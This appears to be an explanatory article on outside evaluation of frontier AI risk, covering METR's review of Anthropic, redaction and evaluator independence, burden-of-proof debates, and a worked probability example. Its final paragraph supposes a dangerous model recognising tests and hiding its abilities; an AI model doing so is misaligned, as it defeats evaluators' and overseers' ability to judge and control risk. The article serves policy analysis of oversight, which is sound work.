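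Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Companies could then learn from one another's safety methods, and researchers who gain less from rapid progress could help set standards. Openness would also make it easier to notice an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to the company it examined. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR acknowledged that its November assessment did not meet this standard of openness.

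A government could read the full version in private. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it. This would allow some oversight without giving competitors the details, but it would not let independent scientists check METR's reasoning.

Greater openness is possible for some questions. Earlier in 2026 METR examined the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The causes of faster progress are probably harder to publish because they are what competitors most want to know.

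Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors from October. The company can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

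None of these arrangements makes an evaluator fully independent, because the developer chooses whom to invite. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises redactions. One member of the November team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Who has to prove what

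The same incomplete evidence can support opposite decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI would make developers demonstrate safety once a system is risky enough. The redactions are a good argument for this view, because an outsider who had to prove danger would need records that the developer could withhold. Companies would also have less reason to look for dangers if they faced restrictions only after someone found one.

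Others think AI should be restricted only once danger has been demonstrated. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and both Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. Supporters of this position can point out that METR itself judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. They can also object that "cannot rule out" is too easy a condition to meet, because every strong model will meet it once the tests saturate. But waiting for proof becomes riskier as progress speeds up. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before, as much development now happens in six months of gathering evidence as used to happen in a year.

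The standard of evidence can depend on the stakes instead of being the same for every system. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L from a dangerous model, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above C/L. Suppose an evaluator puts that probability at 20%, then lowers it to about 2.6% after the model fails a good test for dangerous capabilities. If the possible loss is 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the cut-off is 5% and the developer can do without them. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the cut-off is 0.1% and the same test result is far from enough to justify going without them.

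Lowering the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 0.1% would take evidence about 250 times more probable from a safe model than from a dangerous one. If there is at least a 5% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and hide its ability, behavioural tests cannot give a ratio above 20, which leaves the probability no lower than about 1.2%. For stakes that high, the developer would also need evidence from the model's internals, or safeguards that work even if the model has the ability.
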